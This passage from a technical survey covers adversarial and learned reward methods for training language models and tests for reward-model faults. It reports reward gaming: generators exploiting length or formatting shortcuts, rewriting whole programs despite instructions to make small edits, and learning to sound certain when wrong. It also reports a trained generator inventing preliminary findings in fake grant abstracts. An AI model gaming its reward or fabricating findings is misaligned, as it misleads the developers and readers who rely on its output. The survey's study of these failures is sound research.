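RAL's clearest lead over the verifier was on formulas, 0.816 against 0.679. The generator started with low accuracy on this task, so its answers to a question were often all wrong. A verifier gives such answers the same score, so GRPO learns nothing from them. The discriminator scored some wrong answers higher than others, so more groups of answers produced an update. On multiplication and Countdown-Code, its scores also tended to be higher for answers numerically closer to the right one.

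### Abstracts that pass for real ones

Bou and colleagues also applied RAL to scientific writing, which has no verifier. In one experiment, the prompt asked for a plausible research abstract without naming a field, and all 5,000 reference abstracts were biomedical. The generator learned to write almost entirely about biomedicine. The variety of its abstracts fell at first, then returned to about its original level. A frozen judge used for comparison did not steer the generator to biomedicine.

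The hardest task was to write the abstract of a grant proposal from its title alone. The references were about 20,000 abstracts of projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2026. The generator had 32 billion parameters and the discriminator 235 billion. Evaluators who had a biomedical PhD or were studying for one saw a real abstract and a generated one with the same title, and tried to identify the generated one. Five leading language models took the same test. An evaluator who could not tell the difference would be wrong half the time.

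| Source of the generated abstract | Humans fooled | Model judges fooled |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| The same generator before training | 44% | at most 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | not tested | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The human evaluators could not reliably tell RAL's abstracts from real ones. They mistook RAL's abstracts for real ones 55% of the time, with a margin of error of 9 points, compared with 44% for the untrained generator's, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The model judges' results are better evidence that training worked, since their error rate rose from 4% or less to 35%, though they still identified the generated abstract in about two thirds of pairs.

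A proposal can also fool an expert without being good. The stronger general-purpose models did worse with human evaluators than the untrained 32-billion-parameter generator, which suggests that the test depends heavily on style. Bou and colleagues found more coherent arguments in the later abstracts, with hypotheses, aims that tested them and experiments to rule out other explanations. But the generator was given only a title, so it invented the preliminary findings behind those hypotheses.

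Training on this task was unstable. The generator would find a feature that fooled the discriminator, the discriminator would learn to recognise it, and the reward would fall again. The discriminator stayed accurate on old outputs from the replay buffer throughout, so it did not forget earlier features. The share of model judges fooled also rose and fell repeatedly, so it matters when training is stopped.

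### Choosing between the designs

Using one model as both generator and discriminator saves memory and adds little time to each training step. RARO's steps took 15% longer than those of training with a verifier on Countdown, and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO was slightly more accurate with a shared model, but the difference could be chance, so memory is the better reason for sharing. However, the discriminator in a shared model can't be larger than the generator.

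RAL's results depended heavily on the discriminator's size. On Countdown-Code, with a 1.7-billion-parameter generator, small discriminators stopped helping or made the generator worse. A 14-billion-parameter discriminator came close to the verifier's result, and only a 32-billion-parameter one exceeded it. Ye and colleagues found no such benefit from larger discriminators in GAD. Giving a 3-billion-parameter generator a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8, and a larger discriminator didn't help a 7-billion-parameter generator either.

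The update gate may explain part of this disagreement. GAD has no gate, so a larger discriminator could quickly become too good for the generator to learn from. The tasks also differ, since recognising a wrong Countdown solution takes some arithmetic, while even a small model may be able to tell one chatbot's answers from another's. A large discriminator will therefore probably work better with a gate and help most where answers are hard to check.

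The evidence on paired judging is also mixed. Pairs helped in RARO, and in GAD the paired loss scored 48.9 against 47.9 for an ordinary classifier, but RAL did well judging one answer at a time. One likely reason is that RAL's reward is a probability. When its discriminator can't distinguish the answers, it gives each about 0.5, which has much the same effect as a tie. RARO's reward comes from a single verdict, which would be 1 or 0 at random in that case. Judging single answers is therefore more practical when the developer can read the discriminator's probabilities, but pairs are still attractive when the discriminator reasons in text before giving a verdict.

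RARO and RAL both need long training runs. On Countdown, RARO took more steps than training with a verifier, because its discriminator had to learn the task before its rewards were useful. On Countdown-Code, RAL with a 32-billion-parameter discriminator needed about 4,000 steps to overtake the runs trained with a verifier. A developer who runs only a short trial could easily give up on a method that would have worked with longer training.

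For distillation, a method that needs much less computation may be enough. Training GAD's largest generator took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed both the discriminator and the repeated sampling. It collected one answer per prompt from the small model before any training, briefly warmed the model up, and then ran DPO with the answer from the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, preferred over the small model's. SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test set, trained ten times faster, and used 27% less peak memory.

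SODA assumes that the small model's answers are almost always worse than the teacher's. This is reasonable for a small model imitating GPT-5-Chat, but not for a generator that already solves many of its training problems, because DPO would then make correct answers less likely. In the RARO experiments, DPO with reference answers as the preferred ones scored 40.4% on Countdown after one round and 32.2% after three, compared with 40.7% for fine-tuning. The reference answers contained no reasoning for the model to copy. SODA is therefore a good first choice when the reference text shows everything the generator has to learn, while the extra computation of RARO or RAL is easier to justify when the generator has to discover the reasoning itself.

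## Adding a correctness check, chosen features or preferences to the loop

A discriminator learns whatever separates the reference texts from the generated ones. If the references are shorter or use fewer bullet points, that is the easiest difference to learn, and the generator can then increase its reward just by changing the length or layout of its text. RAL's multiplication and formula tasks allowed little variation of this kind, but programs, explanations and stories can differ in many such ways. Several methods therefore restrict the discriminator's input or add another source of information to the reward, such as a verifier, the final answers or human comparisons.

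### A verifier multiplied by a discriminator

Some tasks have a verifier that checks only part of what matters. A bug fix can pass every test and still be of little use to a programmer if it replaces the whole program. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, introduce verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning (VARL) for such tasks. Its reward for an output y is

v(y) · D(φ(y)),

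where v(y) is 1 if y passes the verifier and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the output. The feature map φ determines what the discriminator sees. For bug fixes, φ removes the generator's reasoning and leaves the program. For stories, a language model replaces each story with a short description of its plot, style and tone.

The discriminator trains only on outputs that pass the verifier. Wrong answers already get a reward of 0, so it does not need to learn to recognise them. Damani and colleagues train the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps and use an update gate and a replay buffer, as RAL does. These measures reduced instability but did not eliminate it.

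Any output that passes the check gets a higher reward than any output that fails, but training may still favour the less accurate of two generators. A generator that passes 80% of the time with an average D of 0.2 gets an average reward of 0.16, while one that passes 50% of the time with an average D of 0.5 gets 0.25.

### Why the reward is a probability

Many adversarial methods use the discriminator's log-odds as the reward, but this works badly when multiplied by a verifier's 0-or-1 score, because a correct fix can get a lower reward than one that fails the tests. For example, a correct fix with D = 0.2 gets log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, while a failing fix gets 0.

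The same problem appears in the averages. VARL's average reward is the pass rate multiplied by the average discriminator reward among passing outputs. Let p be the distribution of features in the references and q their distribution in the generator's passing outputs. With the best possible discriminator, the average log-odds among passing outputs equal −KL(q ‖ p), which is never positive. They are −0.59 with the probabilities from the three-sentence language, so raising the pass rate from 50% to 80% would lower VARL's average reward from −0.29 to −0.47. With D as the reward, the average among passing outputs is 0.38, and the same improvement raises VARL's average reward from 0.19 to 0.31.

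Damani and colleagues compare four ways of turning D into a reward. The last column gives the divergence that the generator minimises if its pass rate stays fixed and the discriminator is optimal.

| Reward | Never negative | Has an upper limit | Divergence between p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(D/(1 − D)) | no | no | KL(q ‖ p) |
| −log(1 − D) | yes | no | KL from q to an equal mixture of p and q |
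| √(D/(1 − D)) | yes | no | Squared Hellinger distance |
| D | yes | yes | Vincze–Le Cam divergence |

The probability's upper limit of 1 matters because the policy gradient averages over a fairly small number of samples. Under the square-root reward, an output with D = 0.9999 would receive a reward of about 100, enough to dominate a batch in which most outputs receive about 1.

The Vincze–Le Cam divergence is

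Δ(p, q) = Σ_z (p(z) − q(z))² / (p(z) + q(z)),

where z runs over the possible feature values. It is 0 when the distributions match and 2 when they don't overlap at all. With the best discriminator, the average of D is Σ p·q/(p + q), as in RAL. Since 4pq = (p + q)² − (p − q)², this sum equals 1/2 − Δ/4. In the three-sentence language, Δ is 0.16/0.8 + 0 + 0.16/0.6 = 0.47, and 0.5 − 0.47/4 gives the 0.38 above. Bou and colleagues cite this result in support of RAL's reward.

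### Small fixes that pass the tests

Damani and colleagues tested VARL on 22,000 buggy Python programs from programming competitions, each with unit tests and a human-written fix. The generator was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Every prompt asked it to correct the code without rewriting it from scratch.

VARL raised accuracy on new problems from 50% to 65%, and its edits closely matched the human fixes in size. Reinforcement learning with the tests alone reached about the same accuracy, but the generator learned to rewrite programs despite the instruction. Supervised fine-tuning produced small edits but improved accuracy only a little.

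One program in the test set had two mistakes. It stored the result of Python's in-place sort, which is always None, and it used ^ for powers, although ^ means something else in Python. The fine-tuned model corrected only the power symbol. The model trained on the tests alone wrote a new program that used a different method and was wrong. VARL's model corrected both mistakes and left the rest of the program almost unchanged.

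Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them made little difference here. Small edits to the original program look human-written whether or not they work, so the discriminator still rewarded them. Multiplication mattered more in an experiment where the generator could exploit the verifier.

Training on the discriminator's reward alone kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues conclude that editing style is easier to learn from examples than correctness. A single example shows that an edit is small without showing why it works.

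This seems to conflict with the RAL experiments, in which discriminators did learn correctness from reference answers. Both projects used the Countdown-Code task, and their results differ there in the same way. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, a 3-billion-parameter discriminator used alone hardly improved accuracy. Bou and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter discriminator eventually beat the verifier. It also beat a VARL-style reward that multiplied the verifier's score by the score of a discriminator the same size as the generator.

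Model size and training time are the most likely explanations. Damani and colleagues used discriminators the same size as the generator and trained them for one pass through the data, or about 120 updates on Countdown-Code and 170 on bug fixing, compared with about 4,000 for RAL's largest discriminator. Bug fixing may also be harder to judge, because a wrong fix can differ from a right one by a single character, and spotting the error may require tracing the program through its inputs. A much larger discriminator might catch such errors, but neither project tried one, so a developer who has unit tests should use them.

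### Stories with a second judge

VARL's other main experiment used 25,000 highly rated Reddit stories. No program can verify a story, so a small Gemini model replaced the verifier and judged whether the generated story was better than the human one for the same prompt. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, made the final comparisons with different instructions. VARL raised the generator's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%.

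Training on the small judge's verdicts alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but the stories became similar to one another. GPT-5.5 labelled 200 stories from each source for 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing. More than half of the stories from judge-only training had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none of the other methods' stories. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human ones.

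Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on the human stories, then trained it on the judge's verdicts with three strengths of KL penalty. Even the strongest penalty left the stories less like human ones than VARL's, and it also reduced the gain in win rate. They explain that the penalty compares individual token choices, while tone and structure are properties of the whole story. Another likely reason is that the penalty keeps the generator close to the fine-tuned model, whose stories often lost coherence and fell into repetitive loops.

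When the discriminator in this experiment read the full stories, it relied heavily on length. The generator's stories then swung between long and short during training, and the small judge preferred them less often. Using short descriptions as the feature map removed this shortcut, but the descriptions leave out most of the prose, so a discriminator that sees only them can't penalise clumsy sentences.

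The story results show that a discriminator can limit the narrowing that another learned reward causes. They are weaker evidence that VARL writes good stories, because all the judges were models and GPT-5.5 still preferred the human story almost four times out of five.

### Positives and negatives from final answers

Another way to discourage stylistic shortcuts is to put the generator's own texts on both sides of the discriminator's training data. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this in reasoning adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (R-AIRL). Unlike RARO and RAL, R-AIRL needs references that include the expert's reasoning. The discriminator learns to separate two groups:

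- positives, which are the expert's solutions and any generated solution that reaches the same final answer;
- negatives, which are generated solutions with a different answer and expert solutions with errors added.

For school maths, the researchers added errors to expert solutions by changing a number, flipping an arithmetic sign or swapping the final answer with an earlier number. For multiple-choice questions, they had a language model write plausible reasoning for each wrong option. The corrupted solutions still read like the expert's, so the discriminator can't reject them on style alone.

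The discriminator gives log-odds scores at selected tokens. The researchers tried scoring every token, every 15th token or only the last token. Each score also applies to the unscored tokens since the previous score, and the solution's reward is the average over all its tokens. For example, if the discriminator scores every 15th token of a 45-token solution and gives 1.0, 0.5 and −2.1, the reward is −0.2. If it scores only the last token, that token's score is the reward.

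GRPO then gives every token in the solution the same advantage, so even the denser versions give the generator no information about which step to change. They affect only how the discriminator learns and how its scores combine.

The table compares R-AIRL, scoring only the last token, with fine-tuning on the same expert solutions. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and MedReason consists of medical exam questions. The last column gives results with a check of the final answer as the reward.

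| Dataset and model | Fine-tuning | R-AIRL | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5 7B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
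| MedReason, Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| MedReason, Qwen3 4B | 67.4% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine settings and lost with Llama on MMLU-Pro and MedReason. Choosing the best density for each setting gives the same seven wins, but only the three wins on GSM8K are clearly larger than the margin of error. The comparison also leaves out the untrained models, so part of the GSM8K gap could exist because fine-tuning on short human solutions made these models worse.

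Denser scoring was usually less stable. With a score at every token, Qwen2.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 38.4%. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to noise from the discriminator, which makes more mistakes when it has to score every token, including those in half-finished steps.

Most of the accuracy gain came from matching final answers. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, accuracy was 31% when the discriminator only separated expert solutions from generated ones, and 56% once it used answer matching. The reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding corrupted solutions raised that correlation to 0.54 and reduced the reward's correlation with formatting, but accuracy hardly changed.

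On these datasets, comparing a solution's final answer with the expert's is almost exactly what a verifier does, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as needing no external verifier. A developer who can make that comparison could use it directly as the reward, and doing so gave higher accuracy in all nine settings.

Unlike an answer check, R-AIRL can score each part of a solution. The researchers inserted one error into correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the sharpest fall in the reward. With Llama and a score at every token, the sharpest fall was within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The reward can also help choose among several answers when no reference answer is available.

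### Eight named features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restrict the discriminator much further. Their method, projected alignment reward estimated from demonstrations (PARED), describes each answer with eight numbers:

- scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, from 1 to 10, which a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model assigns;
- the shares of five topics, which a statistical model infers from the answer's vocabulary;
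- the answer's length in tokens.

The discriminator is a logistic regression, D = σ(w·P(z) + b), where z holds the eight features and P(z) adds their squares and the products of every pair, for 44 terms in total. The generator's reward is log D. After an initial fit, the program keeps refitting the weights w during training, with the original data counting for half of the fit and recent outputs and their references for the other half. A developer can read the weights to see which features or combinations raise the reward, such as length, or length combined with harmlessness.

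This simplicity limits what the generator can learn from the reward. Once the references and the generated answers have the same averages for all 44 terms, the discriminator can do no better than chance. Suppose half of the references are 400 tokens long and half are 800. If the generated answers' lengths form a bell curve around 600 with a standard deviation of 200, they have the same average length and average squared length as the references, so PARED couldn't distinguish the two sets by length alone. It also can't reward anything that the features leave out, such as whether a particular fact is true.

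In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 reference answers, half for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own discriminator, and a single generator learned to answer both. A Gemini model then compared each trained generator's answers with those of its original model. The table gives win rates excluding ties. "Scores as reward" means maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no discriminator.

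| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Scores as reward | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then scores as reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

On Qwen, PARED after fine-tuning reached 85.8%, compared with 79.0% for fine-tuning alone. PARED's lead over DPO is small enough to be due to chance. Maximising the two scores made the fine-tuned Qwen model worse, which suggests the references contained useful information about how to balance the features.

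With Gemma, by contrast, maximising the scores beat PARED by 14 points after fine-tuning and by 17 without it. PARED's gain over fine-tuning came mainly from answers for children, with no improvement for adults. When PARED started from the original Gemma model, the generator barely learned to match the references. A measure of the distance between generated and reference features fell by only 10%, compared with 69% for Qwen.

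A closer match to the references does not explain the best result either. After fine-tuning, Qwen's features were already close to the references', and PARED roughly tripled the distance between them while the win rate rose. The reward evidently changed the fine-tuned model in a way that raised its win rate, but not simply by moving it towards the average reference. Wiliński and colleagues measured the win rate with a single model judge, which may be biased towards certain styles or lengths.

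PARED may be most useful when references are scarce. With 500 references, fine-tuning Qwen gave a win rate of 57.9%, and adding PARED raised it to 65.5%. PARED without fine-tuning did about as well, at 64.6%. PARED also helped on a different set of prompts with 4,000 references from DeepSeek-V3.2. There, fine-tuning alone reached 56.1%, PARED alone reached 71.7%, and PARED after fine-tuning reached 66.6%.

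### One reward from references and comparisons

Many developers have both reference texts and human comparisons. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model learns only from the comparisons. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, fit one reward to both. Their method, alignment with integrated human feedback (AIHF), maximises

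w·L₁ + L₂.

L₁ is the average log-probability of the references under the best generator for the current reward, including a KL penalty. L₂ is the average log-probability of the labellers' choices under the Bradley–Terry model. The weight w sets the influence of the references.

Computing L₁ exactly would require training a new generator for every small change in the reward. AIHF alternates instead. It trains the current generator against the reward for a while, then updates the reward in the direction

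w·[∇R(reference) − ∇R(generated)] + (1 − σ(gap))·[∇R(chosen) − ∇R(rejected)],

where "gap" is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. The first part is the maximum entropy IRL update, and the second is the Bradley–Terry update. If w is 0, the method reduces to ordinary RLHF.

Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two equally good answers, A and B. The first two rows of the table are their examples, and the third follows from the same formulas. The last two columns give the trained generator's probability of writing A, with β = 1.

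| References (A–B) | Comparisons won (A–B) | RLHF | AIHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 6–4 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 6–4 | 50–50 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 50–50 | 90–10 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

RLHF multiplies the odds from the two datasets, so a chance imbalance in the smaller one has its full effect. AIHF effectively pools the counts. In the first row, A's 50 appearances in references and 6 comparison wins give 56 out of 110.

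Pooling assumes that references and comparisons measure the same thing. The third row shows a case where they don't, because people write both answers equally often but clearly recognise A as better. RLHF then relies on the comparisons, while AIHF favours A less strongly because it also fits the references. Researchers often collect comparisons because people can judge text better than they write it, so this could be a serious disadvantage of AIHF.

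In experiments, AIHF improved most on RLHF when comparisons were scarce. Li and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 10,000 references and scored its answers with a separate reward model. With 5,000 comparisons, AIHF averaged 1.17 and RLHF 0.71. With 10,000 comparisons, the scores were 1.19 and 0.90.

The advantage was smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model with 208,000 references and 61,000 comparisons. AIHF averaged 64.75% across six standard benchmarks, compared with 63.19% for DPO. A simpler version, which adds a fine-tuning loss to the DPO loss and trains no separate reward model, reached 64.29%. AIHF's reward model scored 72.63% on RewardBench, compared with 71.15% for one fitted only to comparisons. The whole gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.22% to 76.75%, while chat scores fell slightly.

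### When each addition is worth its cost

VARL needs a second model as large as the generator and, for stories, another language model to describe every output. Using these extra models is reasonable when a verifier exists, good examples are plentiful and the missing quality is hard to define. If the developer can measure the quality directly, a simple penalty may be enough. A limit on edit size, for instance, might have prevented the rewritten programs with almost no extra computation, but Damani and colleagues did not include one as a baseline.

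R-AIRL is harder to justify for training alone. An answer check worked better, and R-AIRL needs written reasoning from an expert, 250 warm-up steps for the discriminator and three discriminator updates for every generator update. The extra work makes more sense if the developer also wants to find errors in solutions or rank answers to new questions.

PARED's discriminator takes almost no compute to fit, but a much larger model has to score every output for helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer who already has these scores should first try maximising them directly, since this worked much better than PARED on Gemma. PARED is worth adding when direct maximisation makes the answers worse, as it did with the fine-tuned Qwen model, or when someone needs to inspect the reward.

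AIHF suits a developer with many references and few comparisons, if the references are as good as the answers people would choose. The generator needs more training each time the reward changes. Li and colleagues could not run the PPO version at 7 billion parameters on their hardware, so they used repeated rounds of DPO on answers ranked by the reward model. At that size, the version without a separate reward model scored within half a point of the full method, so it makes sense to try that version first.

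## Testing a learned reward before relying on it

Before training with a learned reward, developers can check it for faults with several tests that cost less than a full training run. The simplest tests require only labelled comparisons, while later ones require new texts from the generator and more closely match the conditions of training.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The first test is accuracy, the share of comparisons outside the training data in which the reward model gives the preferred text the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. The test pairs should use different prompts from the training pairs, because otherwise one of the texts in a test pair may also be in the training data. With 1,000 pairs and an accuracy near 75%, the margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points, so small differences between reward models may be due to chance.

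No reward model can predict individual labellers' choices with 100% accuracy if people disagree. Suppose two labellers agree on 73% of pairs, as in the InstructGPT project. If they are equally likely to disagree on every pair, a reward model that always picks the more popular answer will match a single labeller 84% of the time. If they always agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the limit is 73%. A reward model that scores 75% on such data may therefore be close to the limit, while a score of 95% suggests that test data leaked into training.

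High held-out accuracy shows that the reward model has learned to predict the labels, but not whether the labels measure the right thing or how the model will score texts unlike the labelled ones.

### Public benchmarks

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is now a widely used public test of reward models. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic and questions with several right answers. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The best reward model at publication, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, scored 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". It still led the RewardBench 2 ranking when Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested it for biases in *One Bias After Another* (2026).

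Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, partly because RewardBench 2 uses a four-answer format. A reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly will rank a good answer above three bad ones only 73% of the time if its errors are independent. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RewardBench 2 as simple pairs, and most of the judges they tested scored around 90%, which made them hard to tell apart.

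Benchmark prompts can also end up in training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from an earlier training set because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 were previously unseen questions from real users, but they are now public, so this protection against overlap will weaken.

Developers increasingly report results on several benchmarks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses RewardBench 2, PPE, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Models with similar averages can score very differently on individual benchmarks. Two older reward models, Eurus-RM-7B and Starling-RM-34B, average 61.8 and 61.9, but Eurus leads by 58.1 to 45.5 on RewardBench 2 and Starling leads by 72.0 to 65.5 on RMB. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists more specialised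 successors, one for long documents and another, Personalized RewardBench, for individual users' preferences. A developer should give most weight to the benchmark closest to the intended task.

### Whether benchmark scores predict training results

Benchmark scores are good predictors of how well a reward model does at best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose from 16 answers per prompt, and the quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the models' scores on RewardBench 2.

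Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers trained generators with PPO against 17 reward models. The weakest produced worse generators, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Generators performed much worse when they and their reward models had started from different fine-tuned models, even if the reward model had a top score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after training.

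Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models against 13 reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured improvement with another reward model, but found similar trends with a GPT model as the judge.

Lai and colleagues compared two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored 87.9% and 88.5% on the pairwise version of RewardBench 2. An 8-billion-parameter generator kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed when trained with RRM-32B. The judges' written reasons differed more than their verdicts. Among correct verdicts, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason 36.7% of the time, against 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. For instance, a judge may correctly choose a sympathetic reply but give the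 reply's bullet points as the reason, and a generator trained with that judge may learn to add bullet points. Checking the reasons is therefore a useful extra test for judges that write them. However, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and checked the judges against them, so the test may favour judges that reason like Gemini.

A more accurate judge does not guarantee a better generator, even within one family of models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story judges at five sizes, some that answered immediately and others that reasoned first. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but generators trained with the immediate judges reached higher peak quality in seven of eight matched settings. Partly trained reasoning judges could also produce better generators than later, more accurate versions. The model used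 to evaluate the generators also answered immediately, so it may share the blind spots of similar judges. A limited follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

A very low benchmark score is a good reason to reject a reward model, but a high score is only a weak reason to choose it for reinforcement learning.

### Best-of-N selection

In the next test, the developer's own generator writes N answers to each prompt and the reward model picks one. An independent judge then compares that answer with a random one from the rest. This takes far fewer resources than training and shows whether the reward model can rank the texts it will have to score.

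PARED, the method with eight named features, shows why developers should test a learned reward before relying on it. Wiliński and colleagues trained its adult and child discriminators to separate the reference answers from answers by another model, GPT-OSS-20B. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a random reference answer scores higher than a random model answer, which is 0.5 by chance. On held-out data, the AUC was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children.

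The discriminators then picked the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B answers to each of 800 prompts. The pick beat a random alternative 383 times, lost 275 times and tied 142 times, so it won only 58.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The figure for adults was 54.1%, which could be due to chance.

Telling two sources apart is easier because a discriminator can use any consistent difference, whether or not it affects quality. Suppose 90% of reference answers end with an offer of further help, but only 10% of the model's answers do. A discriminator that checks only for this offer has an AUC of 0.90, because the reference alone contains the offer in 81% of pairs and half of the 18% that tie count as correct. Among 16 model answers, at least one will usually contain the offer, and the discriminator will pick it. If the offer makes no difference to quality, that pick will win half the time.

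Wiliński and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the 16 answers were too alike for any selection to help much. A developer can check this by having a stronger judge choose from the same answers. If the stronger judge's picks also rarely win, the main limit is the generator's lack of variety.

Best-of-16 selection is still an easy test for a learned reward. It can only return texts the generator already writes fairly often, while reinforcement learning can make rare texts common. Selection also uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning depends on the size of the gaps between them.

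### Controlled edits

The developer can use controlled edits to test the reward for specific faults. This involves changing one property of a text, such as its length, format or stated confidence, while keeping its quality as constant as possible, and checking whether the score changes.

A few examples can be enough to find a strong bias. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a reward learned from users' clicks on suggestions for editing images. The researchers padded ten suggestions with unnecessary words, and the reward rose all ten times. If padding were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, this would happen about once in a thousand tries. Training on click preferences alone then lengthened the average suggestion from 11.9 to 17.0 characters.

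Fein and colleagues used answers to school maths problems to test five reward models for length bias. They compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, then with a padded version of the correct one. Padding raised the average length of the correct answers from 171 words to 477. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. An older model chose it much more often when it was padded. Several newer ones chose it less often, probably because their developers overcorrected when curating the training data to remove a preference for long answers.

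Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers reduced the accuracy of five reward models by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models tended to score the confident one higher. A generator trained on such a reward could learn to sound certain when it is wrong.

The RM-Bench benchmark includes a similar test. In its hard comparisons, the worse answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that one 27-billion-parameter Skywork model was right in 88.9% of the easy comparisons but only 42.1% of the hard ones, so in more than half of the hard comparisons it scored the more elaborate answer above the better one. A newer 8-billion-parameter Skywork model was right in 97.0% of the easy comparisons and 86.5% of the hard ones.

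These tests depend on edits that don't change quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that longer answers often earn higher scores because they contain more information, so a test for length bias should add padding rather than detail. Controlled edits also reveal only the biases someone thought to test for.

### Whether the scores are spread out enough

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still teach very slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the generator's average score for that prompt:

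Var = average of (r(x,y) − r̄(x))², for y drawn from the generator.

When all the likely answers have nearly the same score, the policy gradient is close to zero. Even if the learned reward ranks the answers perfectly, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount provably grows at least in proportion to Var^(−1/3), where Var is the variance of the reward over the policy's answers.

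Suppose a generator writes answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true qualities are 0, 0.5 and 1. The generator has one adjustable number per answer, and training follows the exact policy gradient. The last column gives how fast average true quality rises at the start of training.

| Reward model | Scores for A, B, C | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance | Initial improvement |
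|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, spread out | 0, 0.5, 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.15 | 0.050 |
| Accurate, compressed | 0.500, 0.505, 0.510 | 3 of 3 | 0.000015 | 0.0005 |
| One pair wrong | 0.5, 0, 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.12 | 0.004 |

For the compressed reward, the average score is 0.5035, so the push on C is 0.2 × (0.510 − 0.5035) = 0.0013. For the spread-out reward, the push is 0.2 × (1 − 0.35) = 0.13, a hundred times larger. The reward with a wrong pair improves the generator about eight times faster than the compressed reward does.

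Multiplying the compressed scores by 100 would fix this example. The problem is harder to fix when most of a reward model's range separates texts the generator never produces, such as gibberish, and the texts it does produce get nearly the same score. GRPO's rescaling within each group helps only partly, because it also magnifies noise. A useful check is to put all the reward models on a common scale, then compare how much each model's scores vary among several answers to the same prompt.

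Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter generator, using a strong reward model as a proxy for true quality. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the generator's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They also compressed the true reward without changing its ranking of answers.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the generator's answers | Accuracy on public answers | Variance |
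|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the generator's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained on public answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
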